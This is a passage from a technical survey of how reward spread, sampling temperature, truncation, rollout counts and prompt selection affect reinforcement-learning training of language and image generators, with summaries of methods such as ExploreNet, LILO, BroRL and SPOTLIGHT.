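Wider sampling raises the probability of unlikely tokens, so it raises the success rate when the correct token is a less likely one, like the minus sign in the baker's problem, and lowers it when the correct token is already the most likely. The harm is greater in long solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.9. It solves the problem 35% of the time, and a group of four is mixed with probability 0.81. If a higher temperature lowers the chance of getting a step right to 0.8, the generator solves the problem only 11% of the time and the chance of a mixed group drops to 0.37, so the scores vary less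 even though the outputs vary more.

Gradient noise is a separate problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes that hard prompts yield few correct rollouts, which makes their gradients less precise. When one rollout in 16 is right, only that one pushes the generator towards success. If it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the update makes that reasoning more likely. When the generator is sampled at one temperature and trained for another, correcting for the mismatch adds more noise.

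Rollouts that differ in content may still push the weights in much the same direction. *SALT* (2026) reports that the gradients of individual rollouts lie mostly in a few directions and largely cancel, so varied rollouts provide few independent signals. The number of these signals levels off as the group of rollouts grows. Mishra and colleagues found something similar in their school-arithmetic experiment.

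Some differences between solutions do not affect the score. A critic that checks only the final answer gives 1 both to a solution that subtracts 9 from 24 and to one that counts down from 24, although these are different ideas. It also gives 1 to each of two solutions that differ only in phrasing. Entropy does not reliably distinguish different ideas from different phrasing, so researchers have to compare the solution methods to know whether wider sampling produces new ideas.

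Another problem is that graded scores can differ even when every output is bad. *CoRPO* (2025) observes that the group-mean rule rewards any rollout that scores above the group's average, even if it is wrong. If four wrong answers score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the generator learns to repeat the last one.

The spread in scores can also come from something other than the sampled outputs. *p1* (2026) studies a case in which those outputs are system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question. Each system prompt is scored on the answers another model gives under it, which vary by chance. On AIME mathematics problems, scores varied less between system prompts than between answers given under the same system prompt. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the reverse was true. When the researchers trained on ten AIME problems one at a time, the gain in training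 reward rose in line with the variance between system prompts, so the useful part of the spread is the part that the sampled outputs cause.

An extreme way to create spread is to add random noise to the scores. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, did this for simulated robots, reducing the noise as training went on, and report that it improved both PPO and another standard algorithm. In a silent GRPO group, such noise would produce an update, but in a random direction, because the noise contains no information about which output was better. Ma and colleagues attribute their gains to random updates making the robot's behaviour more varied, so that it may come across a real reward.

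### A direct test on image generation

Testing whether reward spread helps requires changing the spread while holding the sampling budget fixed. Li, Han and colleagues did this in *ExploreNet* (September 2026) with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that starts from random noise and, in this experiment, removed it in 25 steps. The generator works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into a picture. The baseline, Flow-GRPO, is a version of GRPO for this kind of model that adds fresh random noise at every step so that the images for one prompt differ.

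The critic was GenEval2, which breaks a prompt such as "three red apples" into questions about objects, counts and colours and has a vision model answer them. Li and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt and trained on eight of them. One run kept the eight with the smallest reward spread, another kept eight at random, and a third kept the four best and the four worst, which gives the greatest spread. All three runs used the same pool of images and optimizer settings.

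| Test | Smallest spread | Random | Greatest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 (used in training) | 0.258 | 0.386 | 0.465 |
| GenEval (object composition) | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| ImageReward (predicted human preference) | 0.941 | 1.052 | 1.108 |
| Aesthetic (predicted visual appeal) | 5.520 | 5.523 | 5.512 |

The model learned fastest when trained on the selection with the greatest spread and slowest on the one with the smallest. Final scores followed the same order on eight of nine metrics. The ninth, the aesthetic score, hardly changed. The untrained model scores 0.24 on GenEval2, and training on the smallest spread barely improved on that.

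Comparing the greatest-spread run with the random one is more informative than a comparison with the smallest-spread run. Flow-GRPO divides by the group's spread, so it magnifies trivial differences when scores are nearly equal. The smallest-spread run may therefore have done worse because of this noise as well as a lack of contrast. Each rule had only one run, but the 0.08 gap between greatest and random is large compared with the variation between Flow-GRPO runs in the main experiments, where the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.0025.

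This is good evidence that reward spread helps when everything else is equal. But all three runs sampled images the same way and differed only in which ones they kept, so they aren't evidence for wider sampling.

### Learning where to add the noise

Li and colleagues then tried to produce more spread during sampling. Their method, ExploreNet, trains a second network alongside the generator. At each step, this network takes the unfinished latent, the step number and the prompt, and predicts how much noise to add to each element of the latent, from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the standard amount. The program standardises the predictions before applying these limits, so the network can add more noise in one place only by adding less in another.

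Once the critic has scored a group, the program compares the group's reward spread with that of the other groups in the same iteration. It then makes the noise from high-spread groups more likely and the noise from low-spread groups less likely. After training, Li and colleagues discard the second network and run the generator as usual.

Over three seeds, ExploreNet's average GenEval2 score was 0.566, compared with 0.496 for Flow-GRPO. Three annotators preferred ExploreNet's images to Flow-GRPO's in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Each ExploreNet update took 1.25 times as long, but after equal training time ExploreNet still scored higher, at 0.532 to 0.496.

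Li and colleagues ran two controls to find out where the gain came from. In one, they raised the noise uniformly until its average variance matched ExploreNet's. In the other, they kept the standard noise, generated 48 images per prompt and trained on the 24 with the greatest spread. The results below are from single runs.

| Method | Images generated per prompt | GenEval2 | GenEval | ImageReward |
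|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 24 | 0.498 | 0.692 | 1.123 |
| More noise everywhere | 24 | 0.437 | 0.735 | 1.188 |
| Greatest spread, 24 of 48 | 48 | 0.555 | 0.721 | 1.157 |
| ExploreNet | 24 | 0.567 | 0.745 | 1.260 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern of the noise matters more than its amount. This is clearly right on GenEval2, where uniform noise lowered the score and the same average amount in ExploreNet's pattern raised it. It is less clear on the other nine metrics. Uniform noise beat Flow-GRPO on seven of them, and on GenEval it produced about four-fifths of ExploreNet's gain. Adding noise alone seems to have hurt performance on the test used for training and helped on several others, but the paper's summary does not make this clear.

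Besides changing how varied the outputs are, ExploreNet gives more weight in the generator's update to elements of the latent that receive more noise. Part of the gain could come from this reweighting, and the uniform control does not separate the two effects.

With groups of eight images per prompt, ExploreNet scored 0.539 on GenEval2, higher than Flow-GRPO with groups of 24. Both runs generated 1,536 images per iteration, so ExploreNet trained on three times as many prompts. But Flow-GRPO's score fell to 0.450 with groups of eight, which suggests that the extra prompts alone do not explain ExploreNet's result.

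### From images to text

There are two good reasons to doubt that learned noise would work as well for text. First, a small change to a latent usually leaves most of the picture intact, whereas changing one token can make the rest of a solution wrong. Second, the parts of a latent have stable roles. Across the latent's 16 channels, the noise ExploreNet assigned to a channel correlated at 0.60 with how much disturbing that channel changed the picture. The fortieth token of a solution has no such fixed role. Li and colleagues suggest that a learned temperature for each token position could replace the noise scale, but they did not test it.

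GenEval2 scores are graded, so two images rarely tie and the second network nearly always has some spread in scores to learn from. When hard mathematics problems are scored right or wrong, most groups have no spread, so a network trained to increase it would get almost no signal on the problems where it is most needed.

Selecting rollouts by their scores is easier to transfer because it doesn't depend on how the images were made. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, using school-level word problems from GSM8K. The model sampled 64 rollouts per problem and trained on 16. They compared four ways of choosing the 16: the set with the greatest variance in scores, the highest scores, a random selection, and scores evenly spaced through the ranking. Choosing for the greatest variance stayed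 ahead throughout training, although they show this only as curves, without a table of final scores.

The mixed-group formula explains much of this advantage. With right-or-wrong scores and q = 0.05, a random choice of 16 is mixed 56% of the time. The greatest-variance rule chooses a mixed set whenever the full 64 are mixed, which happens 96% of the time. The highest-score rule can do worse than random choice. If at least 16 of the 64 answers are right, it keeps only right answers, and because the program computes the weights within the chosen set, the model is not updated.

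Xu and colleagues' critic, however, scored formatting as well as correctness. It gave one point for a correct answer, one for the required format and up to one more for correctly placed tags. A wrong answer in perfect format therefore scored 2, higher than a right answer with no tags, which scored 1. Some of the spread in scores that the rule selected for came from formatting, particularly early in training, when a model is still learning the format.

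They also report that the method reached nearly the baseline's best accuracy 1.7 to 3 times faster in elapsed time in six settings. Besides the selection rule, the runs differed in how many rollouts they generated or trained on. In the four settings with a single graphics processor, the method generated two to eight times as many rollouts per problem as the baseline. In the other two, both generated 512, but the baseline trained on all of them and the method on only 128, so the method's updates took less computation.

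### Choosing prompts by their variance

Another way to get mixed groups is to choose prompts that the generator sometimes solves. This raises reward spread without making the outputs for any prompt more varied. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly notes that methods which move rollouts from one prompt to another don't change the distribution within each prompt.

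Foster and colleagues built their method, LILO, on this idea. Before each update, the generator makes eight attempts at each question in a pool four times the size of the batch. LILO estimates q for each question, ranks the questions by q(1 − q) and trains on the top quarter. The researchers used PPO and VinePPO, a variant that estimates expected scores from extra rollouts, to train a model with about 1 billion parameters, and GRPO to train one with 1.5 billion.

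| Algorithm and training data | Baseline accuracy (%) | With LILO (%) | Reduction in steps to reach baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1 | 53.2 | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5 | 37.1 | 1.5 times |

With PPO and GRPO, LILO can need fewer training steps but more sampling, because it draws four times as many rollouts per step. On MATH, PPO with LILO reached the baseline's best accuracy in 2.5 times fewer steps but used about 1.6 times as many rollouts as the baseline. GRPO with LILO needed about 2.7 times as many. Foster and colleagues argue that sampling takes little time compared with updating, and in their PPO runs LILO made each step only 27% longer. VinePPO gives the fairest comparison, because it already draws hundreds of rollouts per question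 and LILO made each step only about 2.5% longer. LILO's gain on MATH with VinePPO was 2.1 points.

LILO barely helped a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, even though many of its training questions still had high variance. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, with or without LILO. A question's variance measures how much training on it can change the generator's answers to that question, but the change may not carry over to other questions.

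Later methods mostly try to estimate the same quantity with less computation. *VCRL* (2025) uses the variance of each group's scores and keeps valuable prompts in a memory bank. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) estimates accuracy from a quantity that its training already computes, then picks the prompts whose estimated accuracy is closest to 0.5. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to predict difficulty, because testing every candidate prompt with real rollouts takes a lot of computation. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) explains that such methods often choose similar prompts because the average squared weight in a group is proportional to the variance of its scores.

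Researchers agree less on whether a success rate of 0.5 is the best target. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems together trained a model better than the full dataset, which suggests that very hard problems diluted the signal. Faro and colleagues instead favour problems that the generator solves only occasionally. Their priority score is zero for an unsolved problem and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, so with eight rollouts, one success gives 0.875 and four give 0.5. Their method scored 71.8 on a dice task, against 33.3 for the baseline, but it also generates new problems as the generator improves, which may account for much of the gap.

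*Beyond Variance* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only two prompts. The model did better with one easy and one hard prompt than with the two highest-variance prompts. That comparison also changed the algorithm, but the results were less reliable when the researchers kept the new algorithm and replaced the easy prompt with a high-variance one, so the choice of prompts seems to have mattered too.

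All these methods depend on estimates of q from a few attempts, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* shows how unstable those estimates are. A published rule for identifying hard prompts returned 74, while another way of combining the same five runs returned 228 from the same candidates. LILO has the same weakness because it uses only eight attempts. A question with q = 0.05 gets no right answer in eight attempts 66% of the time, and LILO then gives it a learnability of zero and will usually skip it. Wider sampling could help most on these questions, because even a small rise in q would turn many silent groups into mixed ones.

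## Widening the sampling: temperature, truncation and number of samples

When the generator solves a problem only once in twenty attempts, a small group of rollouts usually contains no right answer, so right-or-wrong scores give GRPO nothing to learn from. Developers can try to fix this by changing how they sample the rollouts, without changing the critic or the training objective. Drawing more rollouts keeps the generator's distribution the same, but adjusting temperature or truncation changes it, and the weight update then has to account for the change.

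### More rollouts per prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a recipe called ProRL and had stopped improving. They raised the number of rollouts per prompt from ProRL's 16 to 512 and cut the number of prompts per step from 512 to 128, so each step used eight times as many samples.

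If the generator solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers 15% of the time, and a group of 512 does so 99% of the time. Both recipes discard groups whose answers all get the same score. This filter kept 41% of samples with groups of 16 and 62% with groups of 512.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for large groups. Raising the probability of one correct answer takes probability away from everything else, including correct answers that the generator didn't happen to sample. They analyse a single update in a simplified model where each answer is one token. The sampled answers can only increase the total probability of being correct, but the unsampled ones can reduce it. The influence of an unsampled answer grows with the square of its probability p, so its expected size after N draws is

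$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

An answer with a probability of 0.01 has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 samples and a 0.6% chance in 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, very large groups of samples stopped correct tokens from losing probability. That guarantee does not carry over to real solutions, which are hundreds of tokens long, because even 512 samples leave out nearly all the possible correct solutions.

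The results on real tasks are below. Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles.

| Recipe | Extra hours | Samples (millions) | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 16 rollouts | 133.8 | 10.4 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 512 rollouts | 98.1 | 11.2 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| BroRL, 512 rollouts | 122.8 | 14.1 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
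| BroRL, 512 rollouts | 173.8 | 20.0 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

BroRL's best scores come from a run that lasted 40 hours longer than ProRL's. A fairer comparison is at 98 hours, when BroRL had drawn about as many samples as ProRL drew in 134 hours. BroRL then led by 0.6 points on both math and code, and by 1.3 on Reasoning Gym. It had also used about 14,000 prompts, counting repeats, while ProRL had used 274,000.

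Liu and colleagues ran a separate comparison at equal training time, about 140 hours each. Across more than 10,000 problems, BroRL's pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points higher. They report a very small p-value, but it accounts only for chance variation across problems, so it doesn't show whether a second pair of training runs would give the same result.

Some of the advantage at equal time does not come from exploration. Generating many answers to one prompt uses the graphics processors more efficiently, and BroRL produced 72 samples a second to ProRL's 37. The learning rate also differed, because Liu and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, a batch eight times as large gets a learning rate about 2.8 times as high, which might by itself make a stalled model start improving again. They tested no rollout counts between 16 and 512, so well under 512 rollouts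 could be enough for most of the gain.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a less favourable result for large groups on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Accuracy peaked at a similar level with 5 rollouts per prompt and with 64. The model learned more from each prompt with 64 rollouts, but with 5 it reached the same accuracy using a fraction of the computation. This difference in computation was clearest for pass@8 on the harder problems, where one would expect large groups to help most. The result is compatible with BroRL's, because a count of arithmetic operations leaves out BroRL's better use of its hardware, and BroRL's stalled model had perhaps already learned what it could from small groups.

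A program can also keep the total number of rollouts fixed and give some prompts more than others. In the training runs in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), more than 35% of prompts produced groups of rollouts with identical scores. The paper's adaptive method cut total training computation by 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one at the same rollout budget, while accuracy rose only slightly.

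### Fine-tuning on the correct samples

An older way to use many samples is rejection fine-tuning, which *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces to work from 2023. The generator writes many solutions to each problem, a critic rejects the bad ones, and the generator trains on the rest as if people had written them. Rejected solutions add nothing to training, and a thirtieth copy of the solution 24 − 9 = 15 adds little, so extra samples help mainly when they include a correct solution that the training set lacks, such as one that counts down from 24.

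Repeated rounds of this training reduce the variety of outputs it depends on. Zeng and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B on competition mathematics for nine rounds, sampling 32 solutions per problem at temperature 1. They measured variety by the proportion of distinct equations among the correct solutions. This proportion dropped sharply when the critic checked only the final answer. The chance of finding several different correct solutions among the samples rose at first and then declined.

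Variety held up much better when Zeng and colleagues added a second critic that scores each step and judges a solution by its weakest step. Both runs used the same temperature, so the change of critic alone preserved the variety. The researchers suspect that checking only the answer favours uniform reasoning.

Before every round, B-STaR adjusts the temperature and the critic's threshold for accepting a solution. It tries combinations of the two on a small set of training problems and picks the one with the highest average "balance score". The score is high when the accepted solutions include many good ones and few bad ones. It is low if only two solutions are accepted, even if both are correct, because that is too little data. It is also low if all 64 candidates are accepted when only 16 are correct, because three-quarters of the data is then wrong.

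B-STaR beat the versions with fixed settings on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions, and its pass@32 kept rising during training. But B-STaR adjusted both the threshold and the temperature, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sampling more widely.

### Comparing fixed temperatures

Later experiments in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied only the temperature for a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The GRPO baseline's accuracy ranged from 38.0 to 42.0 depending on the sampling temperature, while the paper's own method, which adds noise to the routing, ranged from 40.4 to 42.8. At their best temperatures, the two methods differ by only 0.8 points, much less than the 4-point difference between the baseline's best and worst temperatures.

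*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) examines why one temperature rarely suits every rollout. For any finished rollout, one can calculate the temperature at which the generator would have been most likely to produce it. This temperature is near 0 for a rollout made up of the generator's most probable tokens, and high for one with several rare tokens. In GRPO runs at temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, rollouts that scored above their group's average clustered around different temperatures from those that scored below it, and the fixed setting generally matched neither cluster. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that sampling at the temperatures of the above-average rollouts would have produced more good rollouts.

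How much randomness is safe also depends on how accurate the critic is. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a student model learned modular addition (addition with wrap-around, as on a clock) from an expert's feedback on the student's own partial answers. With accurate feedback, one version of the method needed about the same amount of data at every sampling temperature up to 0.5. With feedback corrupted at a rate of 0.2, the highest temperatures substantially hurt learning. The paper attributes this to too much exploration, which leads the student into partial answers where the expert's advice is of little use.

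### Sampling at one temperature and training for another

Sampling at any temperature other than 1 draws outputs from a flatter or sharper distribution than the one the policy gradient assumes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains this for whole responses, whose probability at such a temperature is the product of the temperature-adjusted token probabilities.

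The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each token by its probability under the generator divided by its probability under the sampler. For the baker's minus sign at temperature 2, the weight is 0.2/0.33 = 0.6. The last column of the table shows the average squared weight for a response when the program multiplies together the weights of a hundred such choices. A higher value means a noisier gradient estimate.

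| Temperature | Chance of sampling the minus sign | Its weight | Weight of the plus sign | Average squared weight, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2,200 |

A temperature of 1.2 is therefore fairly safe, but 2 is not. Low temperatures also cause trouble, because the minus sign is rarely sampled and gets a very large weight when it is.

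Leaving out the correction biases the update. Suppose the critic gives every rollout a score of 1 and the program does not subtract the average score. In the generator with one adjustable weight, sampling the minus sign pushes the weight up by 0.8, and sampling the plus sign pushes it down by 0.2. At temperature 1 the expected push is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. At temperature 2 it is 0.33 × 0.8 − 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the minus sign becomes more likely even though the scores do not favour it.

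*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general result that a constant positive score pulls the generator towards the sampler's distribution. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, but this only partly removes the drift, because rollouts that share a good opening can all score above the mean. The tokens after that opening then still drift towards the sampler's distribution.

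Exact correction has a drawback too, because long responses produce extreme ratios. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls plain importance sampling infeasible for this reason, whether the program weights single tokens or whole responses. Weighting tokens separately avoids multiplying the ratios together. But as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it corrects only the probability of each token given the text before it, not the probability of reaching that text.

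Most programs therefore cap the weights, which is called truncated importance sampling. With a cap of 2, the minus sign sampled at temperature 0.5 gets a weight of 2 instead of 3.4. It then contributes 0.12 to the average instead of its true share of 0.2, so some of the drift returns. A program can avoid weights altogether by also applying temperature 2 in the update, so that the update matches the sampler. But training then improves the generator's behaviour at temperature 2, and improves its behaviour at temperature 1 only indirectly.

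Even at temperature 1, the software for sampling and the software for training assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this happens because they round numbers differently. The gap widens when developers sample with low-precision numbers to save time.

*AIS* (2026) studies that case and reports that the mismatch can make training collapse if left uncorrected, but that early in training it helps a little by exposing the generator to outputs it would otherwise rarely sample. The method therefore adjusts the strength of the correction from batch to batch. It matched full-precision sampling on most tasks and generated rollouts 1.5 to 2.76 times as fast. The accidental exploration probably added little, since the method mostly matched full precision rather than beating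 it.

### Hot at the start, cool at the end

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, change the temperature within each response. Early tokens often determine the approach to a problem, whereas a random choice in the middle of a calculation usually causes an error. In a test with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, branching into several continuations early in a response gave higher majority-vote accuracy than branching late.

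They support the idea with a general claim that average entropy falls from one token to the next. It did fall in the model they measured, but it can also rise, as when a response opens with a stock phrase and then chooses a method.

Their method, exploratory annealed decoding, sets the temperature for token t to

$$\tau_t=\max\big(1+\tau_{\max}-e^{t/d},\;\tau_{\min}\big)$$

The starting temperature is 1.2, and for the smaller models the floor is 0.1. The constant d sets how slowly the temperature falls. It begins at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, because responses get longer. A few template tokens at the very beginning stay at temperature 1. Counting from where the schedule starts, these settings give:

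| Training step | Temperature drops below 1 at token | Temperature reaches 0.1 at token | Temperature at token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 96 | 390 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 461 | 1,874 | 1.12 |

So at the start of training, the generator explores for only five tokens and writes the rest of its response almost greedily. At a temperature of 0.1, it would write the minus sign in the baker's problem in fewer than one in a million samples.

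Yang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, using the same data and training algorithm and turning off the usual filter for groups with identical scores. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the schedule gave higher pass@16 than any fixed temperature. It also helped a 7-billion-parameter model. For that model, they raised the schedule's minimum temperature to 0.8 because very low temperatures made it write plausible but wrong solutions. The advantage shrank when every method drew 16 rollouts per prompt.

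The comparison is well controlled, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the high starting temperature. The schedule is also much colder than the baselines for most of the response, and no fixed baseline was colder than 0.6. A run that started at temperature 1 and then cooled would show how much the extra heat contributes. The schedule also improved majority voting in models not trained with it, so it may help in training partly because it produces more correct answers.

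Yang and colleagues trained with and without truncated importance sampling. The schedule had the highest pass@16 on both small models without this correction, and on the Llama model with it. The correction was essential for keeping the gains on a stricter measure, the worst of 16 samples, so uncorrected training still found good answers but became less reliable across attempts.

### A temperature for each prompt

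Yang and colleagues' method uses one schedule for all prompts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead raises the temperature for prompts that the generator keeps failing and lowers it for prompts it has mastered. For each prompt, the program counts successes and failures, giving older results less weight. It combines these counts with a target success rate, which rises from 0.25 to 0.5 during training, to form a probability distribution, and draws a random estimate of the current success rate from it. The temperature is 1 if the estimate equals the target, a set maximum such as 1.5 if the estimate is 0, and the inverse of that maximum, 0.67, if the estimate is 1.

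Suppose the target is 0.25 and the generator has failed a prompt on all 16 attempts. The estimate averages 0.03, which gives a temperature of about 1.43. With eight successes in 16 attempts, the estimate averages 0.47 and the temperature is about 0.89.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares, and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The results are averages over five runs.

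| Game and algorithm | pass@1, fixed | pass@1, adaptive | pass@128, fixed | pass@128, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, PPO | 46.5 | 61.1 | 55.0 | 69.7 |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 36.5 | 39.1 | 55.3 | 72.5 |
| FrozenLake, PPO | 63.7 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 63.4 | 67.3 | 77.8 | 81.2 |

The 14.6-point gain in pass@1 for PPO on Sokoban overstates the benefit. For PPO, Oh and colleagues tested the final model of each run, and plain PPO had been getting worse on Sokoban since step 150. For GRPO, they tested the model with the best validation score from each run, and the gains in pass@1 were 2.6 and 3.9 points. They also chose the maximum temperature for PPO because it did best in these two games, which biases the results slightly in the method's favor.

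The adaptive temperature raised pass@128 in all four comparisons, by 3.4 to 17.2 points. The untrained model still scored higher than any trained version, with 76.6 on Sokoban and 89.1 on FrozenLake. Training with the adaptive temperature preserved more of the model's original ability to solve problems within 128 attempts, but did not raise the total solved above the untrained model's.

Oh and colleagues also prove that raising the sampling temperature on a hard prompt makes useful groups more frequent, provided that it raises the generator's success rate. A higher temperature can instead lower that rate, for example by introducing an error into one step of a ten-step solution. In their PPO runs, raising the temperature on hard prompts left fewer prompts without any success than using a fixed temperature did, so the condition seems to have held often enough there.

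### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Top-p and top-k sampling reduce exploration because they rule out unlikely tokens entirely, but some training methods do this on purpose. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens at every position. One absurd choice can ruin a rollout, and the low score then counts against all the rollout's other tokens.

Natural language policy optimization (NLPO), from 2022, adds a top-p cutoff to PPO for this reason. Qian, Xu and Dupenloup, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a Stanford course project, describe two versions. One applies the cutoff using the generator's current probabilities, and the other uses those of an older copy of the generator, updated only periodically. The older copy made training steadier, so they used it to compare several cutoff rules.

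The generator, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, had to continue film reviews as positively as possible. A sentiment classifier scored its continuations from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, so a lower value suggests more natural text.

| Cutoff rule | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.919 | 46.75 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 (NLPO) | 0.982 | 64.35 |
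| Remove tokens with probability up to 10⁻⁷ | 0.993 | 96.93 |
| Remove tokens below a limit that depends on entropy | 0.962 | 81.45 |
| Keep the most typical 20% of the probability | 0.845 | 73.49 |
| Adjust k to hold perplexity steady | 0.678 | 106.13 |

The rule with the highest sentiment score removes only tokens with a probability below 10⁻⁷, which together could account for at most 0.5% of the probability. The rule that kept just 20% of the probability did worse than no cutoff. In this small experiment, removing the least likely tokens seems to have helped, but strong narrowing did not. Every cutoff also made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity. Qian and colleagues had tuned the rules on a different, artificial task.

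Reweighting cannot correct the mismatch that truncation causes. With p = 0.5, the program samples the plus sign every time. The plus sign can be given its correct weight of 0.8, but the minus sign never appears, so there is no sample to weight. The estimated average score is therefore 0, when the true value is 0.2.

Drawing more samples does not correct for truncation. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the error of an average over truncated samples into chance error from having few samples and a gap between the truncated distribution and the full one. More samples shrink only the chance error. The gap can also be larger than one would expect from the cutoff. If a top-p of 0.9 removed a full tenth of the probability at each of 100 tokens, the responses that could still be sampled would have a combined probability of only 0.003% under the full distribution.

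### Choosing the settings by their reward spread

B-STaR picks its settings by the quality of the accepted answers, while *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) picks random seeds by the spread of their rewards. *SPOTLIGHT* trains Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter image generator that starts each image from noise set by the seed. Before each training iteration, it tries many seeds per prompt, scores the resulting images and keeps the seeds with the highest and lowest scores. The generator then makes the training images from those seeds.

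Trying out seeds normally lengthens every iteration. Spotlight runs the trials while the main processors update the weights, using spot GPUs that would usually sit idle during that time. Spot GPUs are spare data-centre processors that cost about 70% less but can be withdrawn by the provider at short notice. The update took 47% of each iteration in one measurement. The trials have to use the weights from before the update, but Lai and colleagues found that a seed's rank among 32 changed little from one set of weights to the next.

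The program still has to decide how many seeds to try and how many denoising steps to compute for each. More seeds offer more extreme scores, while fewer steps make each trial cheaper but less accurate. Spotlight treats every combination that fits into the available time as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The payoff is

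$$r=\frac{\bar\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\bar\sigma_{\text{unexplored}}}$$

where the numerator is the average standard deviation of the scores over all prompts in the batch, and the denominator is the same average over four prompts that use random seeds. Dividing by the second value matters because the generator's ordinary spread changes during training. The program favours combinations with a high recent payoff and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

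Lai and colleagues tested Spotlight on rendering text in images and on composing objects. It reached the target scores up to four times as fast as the baselines and ended with higher scores on both tasks. The total cost was 1.4 to 3.6 times lower than for other systems with spot GPUs, and 1.9 to 6.4 times lower than for systems without them. Spotlight did more computation per iteration than a system that leaves the spot GPUs idle, so these savings in time and money don't show what seed selection would gain at equal computation.

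They call the training on-policy because the updated generator makes the final images. But it makes them from seeds that the program selected for their extreme scores, so the images are not a random sample of the generator's output. Changing the temperature would have a similar effect.

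## How training narrows outputs, and objectives that reward variety

Temperature and truncation change how a program samples from the generator's probabilities, but training changes the probabilities themselves, usually concentrating them on fewer outputs. At the same temperature, the rollouts for a prompt become more alike, so more groups have the same score for every rollout, and a critic's written comments repeatedly cover the same few mistakes. Researchers have tried to slow this narrowing with training objectives that reward spread-out token probabilities or give extra reward to whole answers that differ from the rest of the group.

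### How much variety training removes

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, careful measurement of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the variety of a model's outputs. In RLHF, the critic is a reward model. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then with PPO and a reward model. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from the model after each stage, at temperature 1.

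Kirk and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, by comparing the summaries' meanings with a sentence-embedding model, and by checking how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other. RLHF greatly reduced variety on the first two measures but did not meaningfully change the rate of contradictions. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The researchers found no clear change on general instructions, where outputs are longer and these measures work less well.

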